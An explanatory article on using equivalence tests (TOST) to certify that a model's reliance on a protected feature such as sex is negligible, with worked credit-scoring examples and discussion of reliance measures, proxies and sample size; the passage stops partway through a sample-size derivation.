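# Equivalence testing for AI audits: can a test show that a model's reliance on a protected feature is negligible?

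## Three questions a statistical audit can ask about a protected feature

An equivalence test is a statistical test that can show an effect is smaller than a stated size. The more familiar significance test can show that an effect exists, but not that it is absent or too small to matter. Since the early 1990s, drug regulators have used equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in much the same way as the original. Statisticians now apply them to audits of artificial intelligence, where a firm or regulator wants evidence that a model's decisions do not depend on a person's race or sex.

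A protected feature is an input or personal attribute, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. A model's reliance on a protected feature is the amount by which its output changes when that feature changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Group disparity, by contrast, is a difference in outputs between real groups of people, whatever its cause. A lender's model that does not take an applicant's sex as an input has no reliance on it, but men and women may still receive different average scores because their incomes differ or because another input is a proxy for sex, meaning that it carries information about sex and can stand in for it.

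### The audit setting

The basic design comes from field experiments on human decision makers, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered in the 1970s. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, covers two famous examples. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers, in pairs that differed in race or gender, to bargain from a script at about 150 car dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. According to the chapter, most such experiments test blindness, meaning whether the decision maker directly uses the sensitive attribute.

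Matching human testers is laborious and never exact, but an auditor can submit the same profile to a model twice with only one field changed. This requires only black-box access, the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that a meaningful audit needs at least this much access, because models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave quite differently.

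In an invented example, a model gives loan applicants a credit score from 0 to 100. An auditor draws n profiles at random from the lender's applicants and scores each profile once with the sex field set to "male" and once with it set to "female". For profile x, the "male" score minus the "female" score is the paired difference, d(x). The paired differences have a mean of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 5. Under the audit plan, which was fixed before anyone saw the data, an average difference counts as negligible if it is smaller than the tolerance, Δ, of 1 point in either direction.

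Many models are deterministic, but an audit of them still needs statistics because the result depends on which profiles are sampled. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, discuss insurance premiums, where the same profile always returns the same price. Even so, another hundred applicants would have given a different mean. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of profiles, measures how far a sample mean typically differs from the mean over all applicants. In the credit example it is 0.5 points with 100 profiles and 0.05 points with 10,000.

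### The vocabulary of a test

In a hypothesis test, the auditor starts by assuming one hypothesis, the null, and tests it against another, the alternative. The auditor works out how surprising the data would be if the null were true. If they would be surprising enough, the auditor rejects the null and concludes that the alternative holds. Otherwise the auditor keeps the null as an assumption, but the test has given no evidence for it.

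Two probabilities describe how good a test is. The significance level, α, is the maximum probability of rejecting the null when it is true. The auditor chooses α, usually 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false in a specified way, for instance when the true mean difference is 2 points. Power depends on the amount and quality of the data, so a test on a small or noisy sample may have very little power.

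A confidence interval gives the same information in a more readable form, as the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. A 95% interval is computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the credit model, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.68 to 1.28 points with 100 profiles and from 0.20 to 0.40 with 10,000.

### Three null hypotheses

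The conclusions an audit can reach depend on its null hypothesis, the assumption it starts from. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes three possible nulls for comparing two probability distributions, and the same three apply to paired differences. Let ‖d‖ be a norm, which summarizes the paired differences over all profiles in one number. In the credit example so far, that number is the absolute value of the average difference. The root mean square or the maximum would be stricter choices.

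| Null hypothesis | What rejection establishes | What non-rejection leaves open | Who must supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point null: the effect is exactly zero | Some effect exists, of whatever size | There may be no effect, or a large one that the sample was too small to detect | Whoever alleges an effect |
| Norm-bounded null: ‖d‖ ≤ Δ | The effect exceeds the tolerance | The effect may be within tolerance, or beyond it and undetected | Whoever alleges a violation |
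| Equivalence null: ‖d‖ ≥ Δ | The effect is within tolerance | The effect may be too large, or small but not yet shown to be small | Whoever claims that the model is acceptable |

Of the six possible results, only rejecting the equivalence null certifies that reliance is negligible. Failing to reject the point null or the norm-bounded null does not certify this, although both results sound reassuring.

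An audit with no data illustrates the last column of the table. An auditor who submits no profiles cannot reject any null hypothesis, so the model is presumed acceptable if the audit tests the point null or the norm-bounded null, and unacceptable if it tests the equivalence null. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore treats the choice of null as a choice about whether the burden of proof falls on the auditor or on the provider of the AI system. This choice matters in insurance, where, as Huang and Hooker note, Colorado and New York now expect a firm to show that its pricing system does not discriminate against protected groups. Testing the equivalence null puts that burden on the firm, but a regulator who accepts a non-significant test of the point null as the demonstration removes it.

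The equivalence null is not right for every audit, because the null has to match the claim the audit is meant to support. A regulator about to penalise a firm needs protection against false accusations, so the norm-bounded null is the natural starting point. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds its framework around a similar division of purposes, though for group disparity and not for reliance. Its "violation certification" prioritises controlling false accusations, while its "sensitivity screening" prioritises reducing missed violations.

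Laws do not always make that claim explicit. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's 2023 rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant". A result can be significant only against a particular null hypothesis, and the rules leave key elements of the requirement unclear. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, this ambiguity can lead to two very different outcomes.

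### Why a non-significant difference certifies nothing

The usual test of the point null divides the mean difference by its standard error to get a z-value. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the null when z is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

With 100 profiles, the credit model's z-value is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, far below the threshold, so the audit misses the effect. The auditor could accurately report finding no significant dependence on sex, but the 95% interval extends to 1.28 points, so the data are compatible with an average difference above the tolerance. Even if the true mean difference were 1 point, a test on 100 profiles would miss it nearly half the time.

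With 10,000 profiles and the same mean and standard deviation, the z-value is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme about twice in a billion audits. The auditor now flags the model, although the whole 95% interval, from 0.20 to 0.40, lies well inside the tolerance. The average difference is real, but negligible by the audit's own standard. Most individual scores still move by more than 1 point when the sex field changes, because the standard deviation is 5. The model's behaviour is the same in both audits. The verdict changed from "not significant" to "significant" only because the auditor tested more profiles, with the switch coming at about 1,070.

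Liu and Gandy give both halves of this example as general reasons why a test of the point null cannot establish equivalence. Non-rejection in a small sample may reflect only low power, while rejection in a large sample is almost certain because exact equality hardly ever holds. A trained model that takes sex as an input will rarely ignore it completely, and an auditor can easily query the model many times. In the credit example, even an average difference of a hundredth of a point would become significant at about 960,000 profiles. The point null is exactly true for a model that never receives the sex field, directly or through some other channel, but the auditor learns this by inspecting the inputs and doesn't need the test.

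Testing the point null also gives a developer a reason to prefer a small sample or an imprecise measurement, because rejecting the hypothesis of no difference can cost the developer money. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini, 2022) discusses this problem in automated tests for learning disabilities in Israeli higher education, where the developers had to decide whether men and women needed separate models. A lender that audits itself has the same incentive. Suppose its model's true mean difference is 2 points, twice the tolerance. If the lender tests only 25 profiles, the test will miss the difference about half the time. Under the equivalence null, a sample that small can rarely rule out a difference of 1 point, so a lender with a good model gains from collecting more data.

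Scientists routinely make the same mistake. In *Beyond “non-significant” results* (August 2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner wrote that interpreting a non-significant result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. The University of Oxford, announcing the paper, said the mistake appears in about half of research papers and conference presentations. Tomek and colleagues say that a small or noisy study should usually be classed as inconclusive. Huang and Hooker's audit protocol allows for this with three verdicts: Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. The credit audit with 100 profiles belongs under Insufficient Information.

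Requiring a study to have good power does not fix the problem with testing a point null. Drug companies long treated a non-significant result from a study with good power as evidence that two drugs were equivalent. Under this "power approach", they tested for no difference at the 5% level, and if the result was non-significant, they checked that the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed the flaw in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). He considered a small study with a tolerance of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. The power approach declares the two drugs equivalent if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2, even though the second result is three times as precise.

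The same thing happens in the credit example. With 200 profiles, the test has about 81% power to detect a true difference of 1 point, and an observed mean of 0.3 is not significant, so the model passes. With 10,000 profiles and the same observed mean, the model fails, although a sensible procedure should not reverse a pass just because the evidence is better.

The power approach also gives no reliable protection against false approval. Many of its users believed that the 5% level of the significance test also capped the chance of wrongly concluding equivalence. Schuirmann computed the chance of declaring two drugs equivalent when their true difference sits exactly at the tolerance. In a study of about 12 volunteers that chance could reach 6.0%, and in a larger one 9.6%, with a ceiling of 20% as studies grow. For very precise studies it fell almost to zero, but the procedure then also rejects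 nearly all drugs that are equivalent. Schuirmann concluded that the hypothesis of no difference is the wrong null for this purpose, and that a power calculation does not fix the problem.

### Origins in approximate hypotheses and generic drugs

Building a tolerance into the null predates the drug rules. In 1954, Hodges and Lehmann's *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* distinguished statistical significance from material significance and modified several standard tests to account for the difference. The null hypothesis in one of these tests is that two population means differ by no more than a stated amount, which in present terms is a norm-bounded null. With this null, a trivial difference no longer leads to rejection however much data the auditor collects, but failing to reject in a small sample still does not show that the means are close.

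Reversing the null became standard practice in pharmacology. According to the article *Bioequivalence*, public concern began in the early 1970s with reports of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. American doctors were prescribing generic versions more often, and a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of drug its tablets released into the body. Two products with the same dose of the same drug could still not be bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbed them differently. Regulators needed positive evidence of similarity, which a manufacturer's failure to find a difference did not provide.

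The study design that emerged for generic drugs resembles the paired audit of a model. According to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original, half in each order, and researchers compare the drug concentrations in their blood. In 1992 the FDA recommended that companies analyse such studies with Schuirmann's two one-sided tests (TOST), which reject the null hypothesis of non-equivalence only if the data rule out a difference beyond the tolerance in each direction. The company must show that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages falls inside a fixed range, usually 80% to 125%.

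The FDA revised its guidance in 2001 and again in May 2026, when it issued *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). The draft, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), makes the applicant responsible for designing a study with adequate power, and recommends enough volunteers for at least 80% power in a test with a 5% error rate. A company that recruits too few people is therefore likely to fail to reject the equivalence null, leaving its drug unapproved, even if the drug is a good copy.

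## Measuring how much a model relies on a feature

The equivalence test for a generic drug compares one number with the tolerance, but a model audit produces a paired difference for every profile. The auditor must first decide how to summarize thousands of differences in one number. That choice can determine whether the model passes, because a model may treat most people identically and a few very differently.

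### Five ways to summarise the paired differences

Let f(x, a) be the model's output on profile x when the protected feature has the value a. The paired difference between the values a and a′ is

d(x) = f(x, a) − f(x, a′).

In the credit example, a is "male" and a′ is "female". Let X be a random profile from the lender's applicants, and let E denote the average over all of them. Five summaries cover most purposes:

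- the signed mean, E[d(X)]
- the mean absolute difference, E|d(X)|
- the root mean square, √E[d(X)²]
- the maximum, the largest value of |d(x)| over all profiles the audit covers
- the flip share, the proportion of profiles for which switching a to a′ changes the final decision.

The first four have the same units as the output, and they always fall in the same order:

|E[d(X)]| ≤ E|d(X)| ≤ √E[d(X)²] ≤ max |d(x)|.

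Positive and negative differences cancel in the signed mean but not in the mean absolute difference. The root mean square gives large differences extra weight, so it is higher than the mean absolute difference unless all the differences have the same absolute value. It cannot exceed the largest absolute difference.

Because of this ordering, an auditor who shows that the maximum is below 1 point has shown the same for the other three measures. Showing that the signed mean is below 1 point does not establish this for any other measure. However, if the signed mean exceeds the tolerance, every other measure does too.

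The credit model's mean of 0.3 points and standard deviation of 5 points give a root mean square of √(0.3² + 5²), or about 5.01 points. Its signed mean is therefore well within a 1-point tolerance, but its root mean square is about five times that tolerance.

The measures differ even more when an effect is rare. Suppose a model adds 20 points to the "male" version for the 1% of applicants who do seasonal work, and nothing for anyone else. The signed mean is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, the root mean square is √(0.01 × 20²) = 2, and the maximum is 20. With a tolerance of 1 point, the model passes on the signed mean but fails on the other two measures. With a tolerance of 5 points, it fails only on the maximum.

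| Invented model | Signed mean | Mean absolute difference | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points for 1% of applicants | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points for half, subtracts 10 for the other half | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds 0.2 points for everyone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the signed mean is zero even though the sex field moves every score by 10 points. The signed mean is therefore not strictly a norm, because a norm is zero only when the paired difference is zero for essentially every profile. Unlike the signed mean, the other measures limit how many people a model can affect badly. If the mean absolute difference is below 1 point, fewer than 1 applicant in 20 can face a difference of 20 points or more, and if the root mean square is below 1 point, fewer than 1 in 400 can.

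A feature such as age has many possible values, so there is no single pair to compare. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, use the derivative of the output with respect to the feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as the feature increases. They square it before averaging, partly so that positive and negative values do not cancel. The analyst also chooses how much weight each region of the data gets in the average, and an auditor has to make the same choice. At a lender where 10% of applicants do seasonal work, the same model from the first row would have a signed mean of 2 and a root mean square of 6.3. The maximum does not depend on the mix of applicants, but it does depend on which profiles count as possible. It is also the hardest of the four measures to estimate from a sample.

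The flip share has no fixed place in the ordering. Suppose the lender approves scores of 60 and above. An extra 20 points makes no difference to an applicant who already has 70, but an extra 0.2 points changes the decision for everyone at 59.9. A small tolerance on scores therefore does not guarantee that few decisions change. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) measures influence in a similar way to the flip share, but replaces the feature's value with one drawn at random from the population. If the population splits evenly between two values, half the draws leave the value unchanged, so the paper's measure is half the flip share.

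### Measures that answer other questions

Many measures of a feature's importance concern accuracy, meaning how much worse a model predicts without the feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as a ratio:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the original data).

The loss is a measure of prediction error, such as squared error. To scramble a feature, the analyst gives each person someone else's value and keeps the person's other features and actual outcome the same. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling does not change the error, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error.

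The ratio can be 1 even for a model with large paired differences. Suppose sex has no bearing on repayment, and a model that otherwise predicts as well as possible deducts 5 points from every woman. The deduction makes the predictions worse, but scrambling the sex field shifts it onto different people, so the average squared error stays the same. Model reliance is exactly 1, although d(x) is 5 for every applicant. A measure of lost accuracy can therefore miss plain discrimination, such as a penalty that has no basis in the outcomes.

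Model reliance does track the root mean square when the model's predictions equal the true average outcomes. Under standard causal inference assumptions, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for this case that uses squared effects, so a feature whose average effect is zero can still have high model reliance if its effect varies across subgroups. When the feature splits people evenly, the formula reduces to 1 + r²/(2σ²), where r is the root mean square of the paired differences and σ² is the outcome variance that the features do not explain. With r = 5 and σ = 20, model reliance is only about 1.03, because a five-point difference is small relative to the noise in outcomes.

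Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, which they could not query. They fitted their own models to the published scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked for the highest and lowest reliance among all models that predicted the scores almost as well as a reference model. The reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex combined and 2.78 on age, prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Scrambling race and sex could raise the error of any near-best model by at most 56%. This limit applies to COMPAS itself only if at least one of those models relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does.

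*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) introduced a test that masks a feature instead of scrambling it. The analyst replaces the feature with a baseline value, such as its mean, and records how much the model's performance on each person improves when the real value is restored. The null hypothesis is that the median improvement is zero or negative. By this test, gender, marital status and age were significant predictors of credit card default in a credit-scoring model, even after controlling for past payments.

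Because the test concerns the median, it can miss a feature that matters to fewer than half of the people. The model that adds 20 points for 1% of applicants satisfies the null, since the improvement is zero for the other 99%. Giesecke and colleagues also allow a version that uses only the model's output, not the actual outcomes. If the feature has two values and the baseline is the opposite value, that version can give the size of the paired difference.

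Variance-based sensitivity indices, or Sobol' indices, express influence as a share of the variance in the model's output. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use four of them, which differ in whether they include influence through correlated inputs and influence in combination with other inputs. The one closest to the paired difference excludes correlated inputs and includes combinations:

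index = E[variance of the output when every other input is fixed] / (total variance of the output).

If the protected feature's two values are equally common at every profile, the numerator is a quarter of the square of the root mean square. For a root mean square of 5 points, the index is about 3% when the scores have a standard deviation of 15, and 25% when they have a standard deviation of 5. The same limit on the index therefore allows a larger root mean square, in points, when the scores are more spread out.

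Like the signed mean, an index that excludes combinations can be zero even when the model relies on the feature. Bénesse and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two independent inputs, each of which averages zero. Each input's index is 0 without combinations and 1 with them.

### Reliance and group disparity

The disparity between groups can be larger or smaller than a model's reliance on the protected feature. Suppose 70% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants at two lenders have high incomes. Lender A gives 80 points for a high income and 40 for a low one, and does not use sex, so men average 16 points more than women. Lender B uses the same scale but adds 16 points for women, which makes the two averages equal.

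| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of men | 68 | 68 |
| Average score of women | 52 | 68 |
| Group disparity | 16 | 0 |
| Paired difference, "male" minus "female" | 0 for every profile | −16 for every profile |

Lender A has no reliance on sex and a large disparity. Lender B has no disparity in its averages, yet its reliance is 16 points on every measure in points. The two quantities are linked by an identity:

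group disparity = (average paired difference among men) + (average score men would get if marked "female", minus women's average score).

For Lender B this is −16 + 16 = 0. The second term reflects differences in the groups' other inputs, and an equivalence test of reliance does not limit it. Certifying that either reliance or group disparity is negligible therefore puts no limit on the other.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes another standard, "equal treatment", which requires attributions to have the same distribution in each group. An attribution is the part of a prediction that an explanation method credits to a given feature. Lender A would fail because income contributes more to men's scores than to women's. Lender B would also fail, although its group averages match.

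### Proxies

Lender A's disparity arises because income carries information about sex. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns to predict default from twenty years of lending data. The data do not record skin colour, but the system uses postcodes, which may be closely correlated with it. Removing the postcode could make the predictions worse, because a proxy can still be relevant to the decision.

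Several inputs together can also act as a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of details. Deleting the protected feature alone is therefore ineffective. Bénesse and colleagues studied a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 in the Adult dataset, which covers the incomes of 48,842 people. They found that much of the influence of sex ran through other variables.

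Companies may use proxies deliberately to hide discrimination, but *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes accidental discrimination by proxy as probably more common. A learning algorithm that rewards accuracy can find a useful correlation without anyone intending it.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test of proxy capacity, the extent to which an analyst could reconstruct the protected feature from an input. The test looks for the range of input values in which group members make up the largest share, because an average over all values can hide a strong proxy. Suppose an input is 1 for a small part of a group and 0 for everyone else. Its correlation with membership may be weak, but anyone with a 1 is certainly a member, and a flexible model can single those people out.

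The threshold must also account for the group's size. Suppose a rule flags an input when 95% of the people in some range of its values are group members. If the group is half the population, values in that range must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members, but if it is 3%, they must be about 614 times as common. Sharma instead fixes the ratio required. Because the test examines the inputs and not the model, it also flags a strong proxy that the model ignores.

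### What switching one field can miss

Suppose an application form asks for both sex and a title, "Mr" or "Ms", and a model uses only the title. Switching the sex field alone does not change the model's output, so d(x) is zero for every profile, even though the model treats men and women differently.

The switch also creates profiles that hardly exist, such as a man with the title "Ms". The model was trained on few or no such cases, so its output for them may be erratic and unrepresentative of its output for real applicants. One such profile can determine the maximum. Scrambling and masking have the same problem, and Giesecke and colleagues suggest replacing an unrealistic baseline with a similar one taken from real records.

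Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of model reliance, which swaps values only between people who match on every other feature. This avoids impossible combinations, but exact matches are rare when there are many features. It also fails when the other inputs determine the protected feature. For example, if an applicant's title ("Ms" or "Mr") always matches their sex, swapping the sex field among applicants with the same title changes nothing, and the ratio is 1 even for a model that uses only the sex field. This is because the conditional version measures reliance only on information that the other features don't provide, and the title already provides the applicant's sex.

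An auditor could switch the title together with the sex field, but would then have to decide which other fields should change. For race, this is as much a social question as a statistical one. In the car-bargaining experiment, the researchers matched the testers' ages, clothes and scripts but not their accents. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends that choice on the grounds that accent is part of what people understand race to be. The résumé experiment kept even the applicant's neighbourhood the same within each pair, so it probably understated how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks. According to the chapter, controlling for many attributes arguably gives a lower bound on discrimination because it relies on a thin conception of race. The problem is harder for language models, where there is no race field to switch, so auditors often signal race through a name.

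### Should reliance include proxies?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that uses a proxy relies on the protected feature. Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with four versions of a bank that offers home loans. In the fourth, the bank prefers white neighbourhoods but hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline.

| How the bank decides | Does switching race change decisions? | Do offers differ by race? | Does the model use race, directly or by proxy? |
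|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses zip codes that indicate race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a selection of zip codes unrelated to race | No | No | No |
| Uses zip codes that indicate race, with disguise | No | No | Yes |

The last column gives Datta and colleagues' verdicts. Neither switching the race field nor comparing offer rates distinguishes the third bank from the fourth.

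The main argument for including proxies is that a narrow definition is easy to evade. Suppose a lender's model deducts points when the sex field is "female", and the lender replaces that field with the applicant's title (Mr or Ms). Every real applicant gets the same score as before, but measured reliance on the sex field drops to zero. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves more generally that, wherever background knowledge allows a proxy, two decision processes can be equivalent given that knowledge even though one of them is biased under a definition based on direct use.

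Those who prefer the narrow definition can reply that it gives the auditor a definite quantity to measure. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes one such measure, Quantitative Input Influence, which breaks a feature's correlations with the other inputs to isolate the model's explicit use of that feature. An auditor can estimate this measure by querying the model, without deciding which other inputs are legitimate.

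A broad definition needs a limit, because almost any protected feature can be predicted from enough inputs. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that banning every input or combination that predicts race would rule out most machine-learned models. They count something as a proxy only if it and race strongly predict each other. They also look inside the program for an intermediate calculation that has this property and affects the output. This identifies the fourth bank, but it requires access to the model's code, which an outside auditor may not have.

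They also prove that no definition in terms of inputs and outputs alone can satisfy four natural requirements:

- A model uses race if race is an input that affects its output.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that reproduces it exactly does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are independent of race does not use race.

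In a small example of the conflict, each applicant's race and a fair coin toss are recorded as 0 or 1, along with a code that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The code alone carries no information about race, so a model that outputs the code does not use race. A second model takes race and the coin toss as inputs and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so it does use race. But the coin toss and the code together determine race. Substituting the formula for race into the second model cancels the coin toss and leaves the first model. The requirements therefore imply both that the same function uses race and that it does not.

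Even with a workable definition, people would still have to make a moral and legal judgement. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, but according to Sharma, lenders generally accept that using them does not count as treating people differently because of a protected feature. Datta and colleagues leave this judgement to human experts, who review each proxy their method finds.

The evasion argument shows that low reliance in the narrow sense is not enough to clear a model. The narrow measure is still useful because direct use of a protected feature matters in its own right, and an auditor can test for it with queries alone. Proxies need a separate test, such as the one in Huang and Hooker's audit, which is based on shifts in regression coefficients. A certificate of negligible reliance should state which fields the auditor switched and which stayed fixed, because a model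 that scores men and women differently can still pass if the title is held fixed.

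## Testing whether a single effect is below the tolerance

The signed mean is the easiest measure of reliance to test, because it is a plain average and its standard error is simple to calculate. Let θ be its true value over all of the lender's applicants. Under the equivalence null, |θ| ≥ Δ, the model is unacceptable because on average it favours either the "male" version of a profile by at least Δ (θ ≥ Δ) or the "female" version by at least Δ (θ ≤ −Δ). The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann compared with the power approach, tests each possibility separately.

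### The two tests

Let m be the mean of the paired differences in the sample and SE its standard error. At the 5% level, the auditor

- rejects θ ≥ Δ if (m − Δ)/SE is below −1.645
- rejects θ ≤ −Δ if (m + Δ)/SE is above 1.645.

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of draws. In small samples the auditor replaces 1.645 with a slightly larger number from the t distribution, because the standard deviation is an estimate. With 100 pairs the number is 1.660, so the difference hardly matters.

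The model passes only if the auditor rejects both the hypothesis that θ is at or above Δ and the hypothesis that θ is at or below −Δ. Rejecting both leaves only values of θ within the tolerance.

In the credit example, m is 0.3 and Δ is 1. With 100 pairs, SE is 0.5 and the two statistics are −0.7/0.5 = −1.4 and 1.3/0.5 = 2.6. The auditor can rule out a 1-point advantage for the "female" version but not for the "male" version, so the model does not pass. The corresponding p-values are 0.081 and 0.005. Each is the chance of data at least this favourable to the model if θ were exactly at the corresponding limit. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger one, 0.081. With 10,000 pairs, the statistics are −14 and 26, and the model passes.

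### Why each test uses the full 5%

Analysts who run two tests often halve the significance level of each when either rejection would support their claim, because each test then adds a chance of a false claim. TOST requires both tests to reject, so the levels don't need to be halved.

Suppose the true mean difference, θ, is 1 point or more, so the model should not pass. The auditor would pass it only after rejecting both θ ≥ Δ and θ ≤ −Δ. The first hypothesis is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%, and also requiring the second rejection cannot raise that chance. The same argument applies if θ is −1 or less, and the two hypotheses cannot both be true. The probability of a false pass is therefore at most 5%. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) confirms that the two tests need no adjustment.

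The argument also applies to an audit of several protected features. An auditor who wants to certify that sex, race and age all have negligible effects can test each at 5%, if the certificate requires all three tests to pass. This requirement lowers the power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a model with negligible effects and the results are independent, all three pass only 51% of the time. An auditor who instead issues a separate certificate for each feature needs a correction to limit the chance that any certificate is wrong.

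### The same test as a confidence interval

Rearranging the two conditions gives m + 1.645 × SE < Δ and m − 1.645 × SE > −Δ. The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval. TOST at level α is therefore the same as checking whether the (1 − 2α) interval lies entirely inside (−Δ, Δ).

With 100 pairs, the credit model's 90% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.12, which crosses the upper limit. With 10,000 pairs, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38, so the model passes on its signed mean. However, its root mean square of about 5 points is still far outside the tolerance.

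With a 90% interval, the chance of a false pass is at most 5%, because the interval leaves 5% on each side and a false pass can happen on only one side. Requiring the usual 95% interval would lower that maximum to 2.5% but take more data. With the same mean and standard deviation, the credit model needs at least 139 pairs to pass with the 90% interval and 196 with the 95% interval.

TOST avoids the main flaw of the power approach, which could reject a drug because the study was more precise. In Schuirmann's example, where the tolerance was 20 units, the upper end of the 90% interval is 20.9 in the less precise study and 13.6 in the more precise one, assuming 10 degrees of freedom. TOST therefore finds equivalence only in the more precise study, while the power approach found it only in the less precise one. For a given observed difference inside the tolerance, greater precision narrows the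 interval and so can only help establish equivalence.

An auditor can also read from the interval the smallest tolerance at which the model would have passed, which is the distance from zero to the farther end. It is 1.12 points with 100 pairs and 0.38 with 10,000. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that analysts should report this number instead of a verdict, because a fixed tolerance is often hard to justify. Critics they cite reply that a model always passes at a tolerance read off the data, so passing proves nothing. Koobs and Koning answer that the number is guaranteed to be above the size of the true effect in at least 95% of samples. They accept that a test at a fixed tolerance is enough when the decision depends only on which side of that tolerance the effect lies, as it does for a regulator with a legal threshold.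 Reporting the number alongside the verdict requires no extra testing and lets readers with a different tolerance see whether the model would pass at theirs.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A model that does not pass has not necessarily failed. Huang and Hooker base their three verdicts on where the interval lies:

- Pass: the whole interval is inside the tolerance.
- Fail: the whole interval is outside it.
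- Insufficient Information: the interval crosses a limit.

The table applies the rule to five invented audits, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a tolerance of 1. It also shows the result of the ordinary test for a zero effect.

| Pairs | Observed mean | 90% interval | Verdict | Test of zero effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | −0.52 to 1.12 | Inconclusive | Not significant |
| 500 | 0.3 | −0.07 to 0.67 | Pass | Not significant |
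| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Pass | Significant |
| 250 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1.32 | Inconclusive | Significant |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.59 to 2.41 | Fail | Significant |

Neither result in the last column determines the verdict. An audit with a non-significant difference can pass or be inconclusive, and one with a significant difference can receive any of the three verdicts.

The rule has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true effect is beyond the tolerance, and at most about a 5% chance of failing one whose true effect is within it. If the true effect is exactly at the 1-point tolerance, about 90% of audits are inconclusive, however many pairs the auditor tests.

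*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how the names of company founders affected GPT-4.1's responses and tested whether nine such effects had changed over a year. The tolerance was a change of 0.20 in d, an effect size measured in standard deviations. The equivalence tests ruled out a change that large for five comparisons, including those for female and Latinx names, but not for the other four, including those for French and Han Chinese names. None of the nine changes was significant when the analysis treated the names as the sample and corrected for multiple tests, so an audit that reported only significance would have put all nine in the same category.

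### How many pairs an audit needs

An inconclusive audit wastes money, so the auditor should calculate the required sample size in advance, starting from a guess at the true effect.

Suppose the model is perfectly neutral on average, so θ = 0. It passes if m lies within Δ − 1.645 × SE of zero. For this to happen in 80% of samples, each tail can contain only 10%, which means that the range must extend 1.282 standard errors on either side. So

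Δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE, or Δ = 2.927 × SE.

Substituting s/√n for SE, where s is the standard deviation, and solving for n gives

n = s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ² = 25 × 8.56 / 1 ≈ 214 pairs.

Now suppose θ is 0.5. The upper limit is only half a point away and the lower limit is a point and a half away, so almost every audit that misses a pass does so at the upper limit. The whole 20% can go in that one tail, which changes 1.282 to 0.842, but the available distance shrinks from Δ to Δ − |θ|:

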